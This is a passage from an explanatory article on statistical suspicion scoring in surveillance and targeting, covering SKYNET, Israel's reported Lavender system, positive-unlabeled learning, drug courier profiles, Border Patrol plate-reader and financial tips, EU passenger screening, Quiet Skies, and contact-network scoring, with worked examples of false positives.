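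The analysts used him to show what the program could do, although he was apparently already on the watch list. If he was listed because of his meetings with militants, as seems likely, then the watch list and the score both reflected his job, and neither could confirm the other.

### Whether the scores led to drone strikes

The 2016 article's title raises the possibility that SKYNET was killing thousands of innocent people. There were grounds for concern, since Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations rather than what people say. The Intercept also reported from other leaked documents that US agencies often used metadata and phone tracking to help identify drone targets. But the SKYNET slides, which describe scoring and mention surveillance of some high scorers, do not link scores to strikes. Multiplying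 the false positive rate by the population gives the number of people the system might have wrongly flagged, which is a number of deaths only if officials attacked the people it flagged.

Zaidan sued over the alleged US "kill list", arguing that SKYNET's classification had put him on it. In *Zaidan v. Trump* (2018), the US District Court for the District of Columbia assumed that he was on the SKYNET list and that he was a journalist, as he said. It still found his claim to be on a kill list "mere speculation presented as a fact." He had not named anyone on the SKYNET list whom the US had attacked. The court accepted that the two lists might be correlated, but his complaint gave no reason to think they were.

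Zaidan's fellow plaintiff, the American journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem, said that he had narrowly survived five strikes in Syria in three months. In one, he said, a Hellfire missile destroyed a work vehicle he had been traveling in shortly before, and the blast flipped over the nearby vehicle he was sitting in. The court found it plausible that Kareem was on the list and let his case continue at that stage. Zaidan cited no comparable incident.

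The ruling against Zaidan addressed his allegations. The government did not have to open its records, so the court did not decide whether scores played a part in strikes. Zaidan was still running Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau in 2015, three years after the slide, which is some evidence that a high score did not automatically lead to an attack, but it is still unknown whether scores ever contributed to one.

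### Learning from known targets and everyone else

SKYNET's analysts treated their randomly selected phones as innocent. *Positive-unlabeled learning* instead trains on some known targets (the positives) and a large population whose status is unknown (the unlabeled). It allows for the possibility that the unlabeled group includes targets nobody has found yet.

It starts from something that a classifier can learn directly, the chance that a person with features x is on the agency's list of known targets. If everyone on the list really is a target, then:

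P(on list | x) = P(target | x) × P(on list | target, x)

The last term is the chance that the agency already knows about a target who has those features. The standard method assumes that this chance is the same for every target, whatever their features, and calls it c. In other words, the known targets are a random sample of all targets. Dividing by c gives the probability that the agency wants:

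P(target | x) = P(on list | x) / c

Suppose the police know 20 of the 100 couriers in the larger country, so c is 20%, and the couriers and the 20,000 look-alikes have identical phone records. Of these 20,100 people, 20 are on the list, or about 0.1%. Dividing by 20% gives about 0.5%, which is correct, since 100 of the 20,100 are couriers. From this, the police could conclude that any given interpreter is almost certainly innocent. But dividing everybody's score by the same number doesn't change their order, so if the police just investigate the people with the highest scores, they will investigate the same people as before.

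The police also need to know c, which depends on how many couriers they have not found. A common shortcut is to set aside some known targets and use their average score as an estimate of c. This works only if no innocent people share the targets' features. In the example, the known couriers' average score is about 0.1%, the same as everyone else's in the group. Dividing 0.1% by 0.1% gives every interpreter a 100% estimated probability of being a courier.

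The assumption of a random sample causes trouble of its own. Suppose half of the couriers cross the border by bus and half by private car, and each half has 10,000 look-alikes. The police search buses and rarely stop cars, so they know many more of the bus couriers:

| | Bus | Private car |
|---|---|---|
| Couriers | 50 | 50 |
| Look-alikes | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Couriers on the police list | 18 | 2 |
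| True chance that a person is a courier | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Estimated chance, with c at 20% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Bus passengers now seem nine times as suspicious as drivers, although the true chances are equal. If the police flag everybody with the bus pattern, they will flag 10,000 innocent passengers and miss every courier who drives. A test on the known couriers would show a detection rate of 90% (18 of 20), but the true rate is 50%.

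### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender, a system the Israeli military reportedly used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants, raises these problems, and its mistakes can kill people. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, is based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. They had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023, and had direct experience with AI that generated targets.

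According to the officers, Lavender learned the features of known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated nearly all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. At its peak it marked 37,000 people as potential targets. The number kept changing because officers moved the threshold. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said they attacked people with lower ratings on days when they ran out of targets.

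The officers said that the system sometimes flagged people whose communication resembled that of militants, including police, civil defense workers and militants' relatives. Their work or families put them in contact with Hamas, which governed Gaza. The system also flagged some residents through mistaken identity, because they shared an operative's name and nickname or had acquired an operative's old phone.

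The specific features Lavender used are less certain. Abraham's examples come from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. The book describes a "target machine" but doesn't name Lavender. The examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. If Lavender learned to use features like these from peacetime records, the war would have made them much less informative. One officer said that Palestinians in wartime "change phones all the time", and people who flee their homes change addresses too.

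Some of the errors may have begun with the list of positives. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defense workers in the training data. The formula above assumes that everyone on the list is a target. In a hypothetical case, an agency knows 10% of an armed group's members, but its list also contains 100 of the area's 2,000 civil defense workers, none of whom belong to the group. If the workers share a distinctive calling pattern, 5% of the people with that pattern are on the list. Dividing 5% by 10% gives each of the 2,000 workers an estimated 50% chance of being a militant, when the true figure is zero. The source described the same effect, saying that the team's decision meant including "many people with a civilian communication profile as potential targets."

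### What the 10% error rate measured

Abraham's sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and found it 90% accurate at identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then approved the wide use of its lists. The error rate of about 10% is a false discovery rate, because it describes only people the system flagged. Taken at face value, it means that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people flagged were wrongly marked.

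That would be a false positive rate of about 0.16% across Gaza's population, close to the 0.18% of SKYNET's first random forest. The difference in precision would come mostly from the base rates. If 33,300 of the marked people were militants, then militants made up at least 1.4% of Gaza's residents, whereas al-Qaeda's couriers were a tiny fraction of Pakistan's phone users.

Sampling error is a small concern here, unlike with SKYNET's seven couriers. A random sample of 300 would have a margin of error of only about 3 percentage points. The checkers' definition of a correct identification matters much more. Abraham describes the result in one place as affiliation with Hamas and in another as membership in its military wing, which is a very different test. Suppose the checkers confirmed 270 of 300 people as affiliated, but 60 of those were police officers or rescuers on the Hamas government's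 payroll. Accuracy would be 90% for affiliation and 70% for membership in the military wing. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the training team, they would have counted the mistakes caused by the training data as correct.

The threshold also matters. B. recalled periods when the system used a broader definition of an operative and brought in "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers." A 90% result at one threshold is weak evidence about the people a lower threshold adds. For both reasons, the true share of civilians among the 37,000 could have been well above 10%.

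B. still defended the system, saying he had much more trust in a statistical mechanism than in "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago." Grieving soldiers may choose targets badly. But finding out whether Lavender's selections were better would require checking both against the same definition of a militant, and the officers described no such comparison.

### Inference and denial

Human Rights Watch (2024) inferred the link between Lavender and positive-unlabeled learning from a February 2023 presentation, in which Unit 8200's head of AI described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that used this method. It believes the tool was either Lavender or another system built on the same technology, but it had no access to Lavender itself. The officers' statements in Abraham's account do not establish which learning method Lavender used.

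Human Rights Watch argues that the method relies heavily on "unsubstantiated guesswork" and is not adequate for identifying lawful military targets. That is too harsh as a description of the mathematics, since the formula gives correct probabilities when its assumptions hold, but it fits this use of the formula much better. B. told Abraham that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and didn't know who they were. The known operatives were therefore unlikely to be a random sample of all operatives, and the junior ones were the people the army wanted Lavender to find. Human Rights Watch also objects that the laws of war presume people to be civilians, whereas a suspicion score creates a presumption about them from surveillance data.

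The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a statement to The Guardian, the IDF denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to "predict whether a person is a terrorist." It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The IDF said analysts must independently verify every target, but the officers disputed that this happened in practice. The military also told The Washington Post, in a statement carried by the NZ Herald, that its data tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process."

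The denial is hard to reconcile with what the same head of AI, "Col. Yoav", said in public in 2023. According to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, he described a system that can "locate dangerous people based on the input of a list of previously incriminated people." He said it did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators weeks. The military may have stopped using that system by the time of the denial, or it may consider that a tool which ranks people for an analyst does not "identify" anyone, but neither explanation fully reconciles the two statements.

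The IDF statement gives a clearer standard than "affiliation". It describes a lawful target as a member of an organized armed group or someone who takes a direct part in hostilities. A civil defense worker who is neither is not a target under that standard, even if Hamas pays his salary. So if the checkers counted such workers as correct identifications, they were judging the system by a broader definition than the military's own.

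More recent work focuses on law and on the scale of the killing. In the interview *“Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system”* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discussed an analysis that found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Ben Daniel argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that AI produced targets at unprecedented speed and made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Daniel's criticism would still apply to a more accurate classifier if officers could lower the threshold whenever they ran out of names. The 10% figure still rests on the officers' testimony from 2024. The military could resolve much of the uncertainty about it by publishing the results of the manual check, along with the threshold and the definition of a militant that the checkers used.

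## Travel and location patterns

SKYNET's analysts looked for couriers partly by how much people traveled. American drug agents had been looking for similar patterns by eye since the 1970s, and the practice reached the US Supreme Court long before police could search databases of people's movements.

### The drug courier profile

A drug courier profile is an informal list of traits that officers associate with people carrying drugs. *Search and Seizure by the Numbers* (1985) traces it to one agent of the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), who developed it in the early 1970s to pick out likely couriers among air passengers. By the mid-1980s, officers were using it at airports across the country and had adapted it for highways. The profile serves the same purpose as a risk score, except that an officer combines the traits by judgment.

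The best-known case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Sokolow* (1989). In July 1984, Andrew Sokolow bought two round-trip tickets from Honolulu to Miami, paying $2,100 from a roll of $20 bills. He seemed nervous, checked no luggage, and traveled under a name that did not match his phone listing. He spent 48 hours in Miami, although flying there and back takes 20 hours. When he returned, DEA agents grabbed him by the arm outside the airport and later found about a kilogram of cocaine in his luggage.

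An appeals court overturned his conviction. It held that facts such as the cash and the short trip counted only if there was also evidence of a crime in progress, and if the government offered "empirical documentation" that the same combination of facts did not describe "significant numbers of innocent persons."

The Supreme Court reversed that decision seven to two. It accepted that each fact was "quite consistent with innocent travel" but held that together they amounted to reasonable suspicion, the fairly low standard that US police must meet to stop someone briefly. The majority did not ask for data but was sure that few people in Honolulu would travel for 20 hours to spend two days in Miami in July. That is probably true, but it only shows that the behavior was rare. If 100 passengers in a million fit the description, agents who stop them all could be right 90 times or five times, depending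 on how many of the 100 are innocent travelers, such as people who paid cash to fly to a funeral or a business deal.

In dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall collected traits that agents had treated as suspicious in this case and earlier ones:

| | Suspicious | Also suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the plane | First | Last, or in the middle |
| Ticket | One-way | Round-trip |
| Flight | Nonstop | With a change of planes |
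| Luggage | None | A gym bag, or new suitcases |
| Company | Alone | With a companion |
| Manner | Nervous | Too calm |

No single agent relied on all of these traits, and a trait can be informative only in some combinations. But almost every passenger has several of them, so an agent who stops someone on a whim can find matching traits afterward. Software with fixed features and weights at least prevents this, because it flags everyone who matches.

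Marshall observed that the people who bring such cases are often guilty, so it is easy to forget that the same rules apply to the innocent. Travelers whom agents search and release have no conviction to appeal, so judges see many of the profile's successes but few of its mistakes.

### From license plates to a "pattern of life"

The US Border Patrol now uses license plate cameras for a similar purpose. The program began about a decade ago and has grown over the past five years, according to Tau and Burke, whose Associated Press investigation described Alek Schott's stop. The cameras photograph passing cars' plates, and software records each plate number and its location. A car's sightings form what the agency calls a "pattern of life", and the system can flag an unusual pattern for a person to inspect.

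Tau and Burke could not determine how the algorithm defines a quick turnaround or an odd route, but simple subtraction would be enough for some features. Suppose two cameras record the car of Mara, the hypothetical interpreter, on an overnight job:

| Time | Camera | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 2:00 p.m. | Edge of her home city | Toward the border |
| Monday, 6:30 p.m. | Last camera before the border | Toward the border |
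| Tuesday, 11:30 a.m. | Last camera before the border | Toward home |
| Tuesday, 4:00 p.m. | Edge of her home city | Toward home |

The trip took 26 hours. She came back past the last camera after 17 hours, so she probably stayed overnight. If a third camera covers the main highway between these two and has no record of her, the software can infer that she took a back road. Registration records would show whether the car is a rental.

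Tau and Burke found that the Border Patrol has stopped people for driving on backcountry roads, using a rental car or making short trips to the border region. It has also tried to work out whether drivers were deliberately avoiding its checkpoints. Plenty of innocent people do these things:

| Feature | How software could measure it | Innocent people who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Short trip | Time between the first and last sightings | Sales staff, repair technicians, people visiting a sick parent |
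| Quick turnaround | Time between passing the last camera in each direction | Delivery drivers, rideshare drivers, divorced parents handing over children |
| Unusual route | Comparison with the route most drivers take | Ranch workers, tourists, truckers avoiding a toll or a low bridge |
| Overnight stay | Outbound in the evening, back the next day | People with a morning meeting or medical appointment |
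| Rental car | Plate registered to a rental company | Business travelers, people whose own car is being repaired |
| Avoided checkpoint | Sightings on both sides of the checkpoint but none at it | People who live on the back road, drivers avoiding a line, drivers whose plate the camera missed |

The last of these innocent explanations could be the most common. Suppose 10,000 cars a day pass through a checkpoint whose camera misses 2% of plates, and another 50 take a back road around it. If the cameras on either side read every plate, 250 cars will appear to have avoided the checkpoint, even though 200 of them drove through it.

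Knowing more about a trip does not necessarily help agents tell innocent travelers from smugglers. Federal agents knew about Schott's hotel stay and his morning meeting with a colleague, but an agent who already suspected smuggling could have taken the colleague for an accomplice. Messages between agents and Texas deputies show that the Border Patrol could find out whether a driver worked for a rideshare service. Rideshare work could clear a driver because it explains frequent short trips, or it could make an agent more suspicious if smugglers are known to hire rideshare drivers.

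The network includes cameras far from the Mexican border. One near Phoenix was more than 120 miles away, and others photographed traffic around Detroit and on the way to Chicago. For a time, the Border Patrol could also search at least 1,600 plate readers in 22 states through Flock Safety, a private company. A driver in a distant city is presumably less likely to be a smuggler than a driver on a remote border road, so adding these cameras lowers the share of smugglers among the drivers photographed and puts many more innocent people at risk of being flagged.

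### Stops with a hidden reason

Officers' names for a stop that a federal agent has quietly requested include "whisper", "intel" and "wall" stops. The stated reason can be trivial. Police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped the parcel driver Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving 50 mph in a 45 mph zone. The deputy who stopped Schott testified that under the state's traffic code "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for." His reports refer to such tips with the phrase "subsequent to prior knowledge", which reveals little about their source.

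Former officials told Tau and Burke that the agency tried to keep the plate readers out of police reports and court documents, and proposed dropping charges rather than reveal where the cameras were. This secrecy makes mistakes hard to count. A driver who thinks he was stopped for speeding has no reason to complain about an algorithm, and anyone who later reads the file may find only a record of a traffic stop. Schott learned much of what he knows by suing. His lawyers recovered group chat messages between the deputy and federal agents that the deputy had deleted from his phone.

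Hiding the real reason for a stop can also keep a judge from assessing that reason. US police may stop a car for a genuine traffic violation even if they want to investigate something else. A court can therefore uphold the stop without asking whether the travel pattern was suspicious, which the justices at least had to decide in Sokolow's case.

The conflicting accounts of success are hard to judge for the same reason. The former agent who claimed 85%, the official who knew of no seizures from plate patterns alone and the deputy who said "nine times out of 10" could all be telling the truth. The former agent was describing results after he had learned which patterns to pick, and he may have sent tips only about the most suspicious cars. The deputy may have been thinking of all his searches, including those unrelated to plate readers. A seizure that followed both a plate pattern and an informant's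 tip would not count as based on the pattern alone. The Border Patrol could settle this by publishing how many tips it sent and how many led to contraband.

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, says plate readers help it identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, but it cites national security in declining to describe how it uses them. When Tau and Burke requested records in Texas, CBP argued that releasing them would help people avoid detection. That concern is reasonable, and Marshall similarly expected in his dissent that couriers would change their behavior once agents relied on a profile. But CBP could show its criteria to a judge or an independent auditor without revealing them to smugglers.

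A former Border Patrol official described the system as a more sophisticated version of the hunches that agents used to develop in the field. An algorithm might well improve on a hunch, since it applies the same test to every car. It also tests far more cars than an agent parked beside a road could watch.

US courts have generally allowed the police to collect plate numbers on public roads, though some scholars think large-scale collection may be unconstitutional. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld the plate-reader network in Norfolk, Virginia, and the drivers who had sued appealed. The Supreme Court's 2026 geofence decision concerned a different kind of location search, in which police ask a company which phones were near a crime scene. These cases are about how the police may obtain location data, and they don't settle whether a quick trip to the border justifies stopping someone.

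### Adding financial records

Some Border Patrol units also look at how people use money. Cox (2026), in *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*, identified Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams in Spokane, Washington, and Laredo, Texas. In May 2026 an agent on the Spokane team sent a tip about Kyle Olson, who was driving across Montana. A state trooper pulled him over and told him it was for a partly obstructed license plate. Olson learned about the tip only because prosecutors had to share documents with him after he was charged.

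According to The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data*, the agent wrote in one of those documents that law enforcement databases suggested "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". The agency would not tell Cox what kinds of financial activity it monitors. EPIC, a US privacy group, says in its analysis *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* that CBP has also refused to explain how it obtained the records.

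Unlike Schott, Olson did have drugs in his car. He was carrying cannabis products home to Wisconsin from California, where he works on a licensed cannabis farm. The police charged him with driving under the influence, and he told Cox that they later added a charge of possession with intent to distribute. Taking cannabis across US state lines is illegal even if a licensed farm grew it, so Olson's case is hard to reconcile with The New Republic's statement that Cox found no instances of the program catching people who had already committed crimes.

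The agency could therefore count Olson as a success, but one arrest does not show how often the financial flags are right. They could be wrong about many people who work at legal cannabis businesses, which often deal in cash because many banks avoid them. A coworker of Olson's who never took any cannabis home might have similar bank records and drive the same roads.

Financial records can look like independent confirmation that a trip is suspicious even when both come from the same job. Gutierrez Lugo's route and cash both came with his work, so an analyst who counts them as separate evidence will overestimate the case against him, as with Mara's border trips and SIM cards. The cash led to his arrest, and prosecutors tried for a time to seize it along with the truck and trailer.

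CBP told Cox that the Border Patrol uses "intelligence-informed analysis" to identify potential threats, in keeping with the law and privacy protections. It declined to discuss its methods or data sources, saying disclosure could compromise investigations and endanger agents and the public. Jake Laperruque, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, told Cox that "genuine probable cause cannot be synthetically generated." He also objected to the hidden reasons for the stops, arguing that nobody can trust systems that outsiders cannot meaningfully review.

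### Airline bookings in Europe

The EU's rules for scoring travelers are public. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send booking data to a national office called a passenger information unit. The data can reveal a person's full itinerary, travel companions and finances, and sometimes diet or health. Software compares the bookings with watch lists and can check them against "pre-determined criteria", which are rules describing how offenders are thought to travel. These criteria can include indirect routes and mismatched luggage, which the European Commission gave as warning signs.

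A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's version of these rules in 2017. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) let the directive stand but interpreted it narrowly. At least five in every six matches in 2018 and 2019 were wrong. The court called the number of wrong matches "fairly substantial" but concluded that the screening could still help fight serious crime, partly because it had already identified some passengers who posed a risk.

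Five wrong matches in six would be a good result for a search this difficult, given that 99 of every 100 flags were wrong in the earlier courier example. But the five-in-six figure includes watch-list matches, which could hide a much worse result for the behavioral criteria. For example, watch lists and behavioral criteria might each produce 300 matches, with reviewers confirming 95 of the watch-list matches and five of the behavioral ones. Five in six matches would then be wrong overall, but 98% of the behavioral matches would be wrong.

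The court also reasoned that states may not use self-learning AI systems that can change the criteria, or the weight given to each one, without human intervention or review, because the criteria must be "pre-determined". It added that people might be unable to understand why such a system had matched a passenger, in which case an officer could not review the match properly and the passenger could not show in court that it was discriminatory.

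The first argument may not apply to a model that developers train once and then leave unchanged, like SKYNET's random forest, because such a model does not rewrite its own criteria. The second argument still applies, since an officer would struggle to explain the combined votes of hundreds of decision trees.

The Court of Justice of the European Union also requires criteria to take into account "exonerating" circumstances as well as "incriminating" ones, which can help distinguish innocent travelers from the targets they resemble. Suppose a rule about short, expensive trips matches 1,000 passengers, of whom 10 are smugglers. A company travel account paid for 600 of the 990 innocent passengers and for one of the smugglers. If the rule exempts those bookings, nine smugglers remain among 399 matches. Precision rises from 1% to about 2.3%, and 600 innocent people avoid a check.

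The exemption works only for people whose innocent reason appears in the data. Mara is self-employed and buys her own tickets, so she would still match. Smugglers might also set up a company account once they learned that having one helped. The ruling does not specify which exonerating facts a state must use, so a state could technically comply with an exemption that clears hardly anyone.

Criteria must also avoid indirect discrimination. Even a neutrally worded rule is unlawful if it puts people who share a characteristic such as ethnicity or religion at a particular disadvantage. Travel criteria can do this because a route can stand in for nationality, as it did in a police project in the Dutch city of Roermond.

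The court also spelled out what the required human review involves. The reviewer may forward a match only if there are grounds for a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime, and the authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's. States must give reviewers objective criteria and keep records of the reviewers' work. The court acknowledged that, with so many false positives, the suitability of the system "essentially depends" on this review.

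The US Supreme Court rejected a rule that would have made the government document how many innocent people fit a profile. The EU court, by contrast, told states to review their criteria regularly and use what they learn to reduce false positives as much as possible. But it did not set a maximum error rate, so a state could do all this and still have a system that is usually wrong.

The ruling left the text of the directive unchanged, so its effect depends on what each state does with its own criteria and review procedures. It also stopped states from keeping every passenger's data for five years. After six months, they may generally keep data only on passengers for whom there is objective evidence of a risk. This protects privacy, but it could make some travelers look more suspicious. If someone has taken the same trip every spring for five years, the next one is probably routine, but a six-month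 record would not show that pattern.

### Quiet Skies

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began using secret rules to choose passengers for extra screening after a man who was not on the government's terrorist watch list tried to blow up a flight to Detroit on December 25, 2009. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), an audit for Congress, a rule might pick out passengers in a certain age range on flights from a particular country. One set of rules, Silent Partner, applied to flights into the United States. A subset of these rules, Quiet Skies, continued the extra screening on a passenger's later flights for a limited time or number of trips.

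Passengers who matched received a pat-down and a search of their belongings or a test for traces of explosives. From March 2018, the TSA also tried to put air marshals on flights with Quiet Skies passengers to watch them. Passengers came off the list after a set period, though a software error once kept 808 of them on it too long.

The TSA had no full measure of whether the rules worked. In January 2019 its officials counted how many Quiet Skies passengers from the previous four and a half years were later added to the terrorist watch list. The count left out about 93% of the rules, and the officials recognized that it was hard to interpret without knowing how often other passengers were added. It also has a weakness similar to that of SKYNET's overlap test. If the extra attention made officials more likely to put someone on the watch list, some of the passengers counted would have been listed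 because the rules had flagged them.

Air marshals' reports offered better evidence. The marshals filed one after each flight with a Quiet Skies passenger and wrote "nothing to report" if they had seen nothing suspicious. Such an entry doesn't prove that the passenger was innocent, but thousands of them for one rule, with no incidents, would have been a reason to reconsider the rule. The officials who wrote the rules told GAO that they did not regularly read the reports. A year later, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the TSA had not set performance goals for Quiet Skies and could not be sure that it improved security (DHS OIG, 2020).

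The department ended the program in June 2025. The House Oversight Committee (2025) put its cost at $200 million a year. In a statement from Sen. Paul's office, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, said that it had failed "to stop a single terrorist", and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem accused the Biden administration of using it against political opponents. In the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics* (2025), Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, said that Noem was lying about political misuse.

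The program's failure to catch any terrorists is weaker evidence against it than it seems. If one attacker boards a plane every ten years and a program catches half of all attackers, it has a 50% chance of catching nobody in a decade. The auditors' criticism is stronger because the TSA could have used ordinary screening results to test its rules without waiting for an attack. Instead, the government spent years searching and following passengers without finding out whether those rules were better than random selection.

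Harper (2025) told a Senate committee in *Counterterrorism Security Conundrums and the Demerits of Watch-Listing* that there had been too few attacks to reveal a pattern, the same argument he had made with Jonas in 2006. He also said that watch lists could grow because officials will be blamed for ignoring a future attacker but usually not for listing an innocent person.

Harper complained that the public never learned what the rules were. One of the few known details is that a member of an oversight office questioned the basis for treating a certain travel pattern as high-risk. TSA officials then reviewed the underlying intelligence and revised the rule.

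## Contact patterns and suspicion by association

The TSA's rules were based on a passenger's own trips. Other systems score people partly by whom they know, so a courier's lawyer, or even the lawyer's sister, can get a high score without traveling or doing anything unusual.

### How suspicion spreads through a network

A contact network maps who has dealings with whom. Software represents each person or phone as a point and links two points when records show a contact. One call in a phone log is enough, and frequent calls make the link heavier. Police can also link people they arrested together. The Unit 8200 commander's book mentioned chat groups as a source of clues about militants, but these groups can link even strangers. A group of 200 members contains 19,900 pairs, most of whom may never have exchanged a message.

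In 2005 two researchers at New York University published an early test of suspicion scoring in such networks. They relied on *homophily*, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Their rule makes a person's score the weighted average of their contacts' scores:

score of a person = sum of (weight of each link × that contact's score) / sum of the weights

The weight is the number of known interactions between the two people. Known malicious people keep a score of 1, and everyone else starts at 0.01. The software recalculates their scores, then repeats the calculation using the new scores, so suspicion can spread to people who have never dealt with a known target.

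Suppose the police in Mara's country have identified two couriers. Nadia is their defense lawyer. Omar carries cash for the same ring, but he meets the others in person and seldom calls them. To keep the example small, everybody outside the table stays at 0.01:

| | Calls with the known couriers | Other calls | Score after one round | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia, the lawyer | 50 | 25 with her sister, 25 with a court office | 0.51 | 0.58 |
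| Nadia's sister | 0 | 25 with Nadia, 25 with friends | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Omar, the accomplice | 4 | 36 with relatives | 0.11 | 0.11 |

In the first round, Nadia gets (50 × 1 + 50 × 0.01) / 100, or about 0.51, and Omar gets (4 × 1 + 36 × 0.01) / 40, or about 0.11. In the second round, the sister's score rises to 0.26 because half of her calls are with Nadia, who now scores 0.51. That raises Nadia's score in the third round, and the two women's scores keep raising each other until they settle. An investigator working down the list would reach the sister, who has never spoken to a courier, before reaching Omar.

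Once the police learned that Nadia was a lawyer, they could hold her score at 0, and her sister's score would then fall to 0.005. Starting Nadia's score at 0 without holding it there would not change her final score, because the first round of averaging overwrites the starting value. The New York researchers had a similar problem. They gave their software starting scores that separated malicious from innocent people almost perfectly, but the results improved noticeably in only three of 11 data sets.

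Their data also never established that anyone was innocent, so no one's score was fixed at 0. When only the known targets' scores are fixed, repeated averaging eventually raises the score of everyone with any chain of contacts to a known target to 1. The researchers avoided this by giving each round slightly less weight than the one before and stopping after 100 rounds. Their ranking therefore depended partly on how quickly suspicion reached each person.

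### The test on simulated terrorists

The researchers used artificial populations of 986 to 16,743 people from a simulator built for a US Defense Department program. The simulator recorded who was malicious. It gave the software an incomplete record of contacts and a starting list of suspects, some of whom were innocent. The software scored everyone, requested more contact records for the 50 highest scorers it had not yet looked up, and repeated this for up to 25 rounds.

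| Innocent people on the starting list | Data sets | Truly malicious people in the final top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 100 in each |
| 6% to 27% | 4 | 34 to 99 |
| 65% to 77% | 4 | 1 to 18 |

The method worked very well when the starting list was accurate, but when the list was bad, gathering more data made the results worse. In the last group, 36 to 46 of the top 100 were malicious after the software had looked up everyone on the starting list, but that number fell as it collected more records about innocent people's contacts.

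Even the good results came from a much easier problem than finding couriers, because between 11% and 48% of each simulated population was malicious. In the data set with 48%, the final top 100 contained 84 malicious people, a likelihood ratio of about 6. If only 1 person in 10,000 were a target, about 1 in 1,700 of the top scorers would be a target at the same ratio. This conversion is rough because a real network would differ in other ways too.

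The simulated malicious people also communicated as much as everyone else but with far fewer people, which made the links among them unusually strong. This pattern fits a lawyer with two demanding clients but not Omar. The researchers wrote that the performance would not support direct action on all the data sets, and they recommended the more modest use of network scores as a new source of evidence.

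### Hops and hubs

*Contact chaining* involves no averaging. An analyst starts with one suspicious phone number, called the *seed*, and collects every number in contact with it. The NSA describes those numbers as one hop away and the numbers in contact with them as two hops away. *What Does It Mean When the NSA Has Your Number?* (Breslow, 2014) quotes a US presidential review board's estimate that if each phone has 100 contacts, two hops reach 100 × 100 = 10,000 numbers. By the same arithmetic, a third hop reaches a million.

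The multiplication overstates the reach if friends share many contacts, and understates it if some numbers have millions of contacts. In *MetaPhone*, Mutchler and Jonathan Mayer (2013) examined phone records from several hundred volunteers. Only one pair of them had called each other, but more than 90% were connected through outside numbers. T-Mobile's voicemail line alone linked 17.5% of them. Numbers like this are called *hubs*. Breslow reported that at a later stage of the project, Skype linked about 10% of the volunteers, the cable company Comcast 7% and FedEx 4%. A telemarketer who calls both a courier and a retired teacher puts them two hops apart.

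Analysts can delete hubs, and the final version of the study, which Mayer, Mutchler and John Mitchell published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2016, allowed for that. They had records of more than 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts from over 800 people, according to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016). They estimated that the NSA had legal authority until 2013 to look at the phone records of most of the US population, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016). They also estimated that a single seed still reached about 25,000 people with two hops, 18 months of records and national hubs removed.

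The volunteers were Android users who had chosen to take part, so the figure of 25,000 is an extrapolation. It also covers everything analysts were allowed to see, whether or not they looked at it. The NSA told the review board that it had queried the database 288 times in 2012, and the board found that analysts rarely took the third hop. Congress let the program's legal authority lapse in 2020.

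*Detrimental network effects in privacy* (Houssiau, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2023) measured how much communication an agency could observe in a real network of 1.4 million phones over one month. Starting from a random 0.01% of the phones, or about 140, the agency could observe 86.6% of all communications under a three-hop rule. A two-hop rule greatly reduces that share but still exposes 18.6%.

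Chaining can still be useful. If the 99 other couriers in Mara's country were all among the 25,000 people within two hops of a captured one, about 1 in 250 of those people would be a courier. Such a list may be a sensible place to start looking, but being on it is very weak evidence against any one person.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In March 2013 the Chicago police began sending district commanders the names of people at high risk of gun violence. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated this pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research organization, in *Predictions put into practice*. The first version of the list used two inputs for each person: how many people arrested with them had later become homicide victims, and how many victims had been arrested with their co-arrestees. The model covered five years and gave recent links more weight.

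The score was meant to predict a person's risk of being killed, rather than their risk of killing someone. For people with many links, it produced risks thousands of times that of the general public. The researchers thought these values were probably an artifact of the formula, and the developers capped the score at "500+". Each of the 22 districts was supposed to get its 20 highest scorers, plus anyone else at the cap. Police staff adjusted the selection by hand, and the final list had 426 people.

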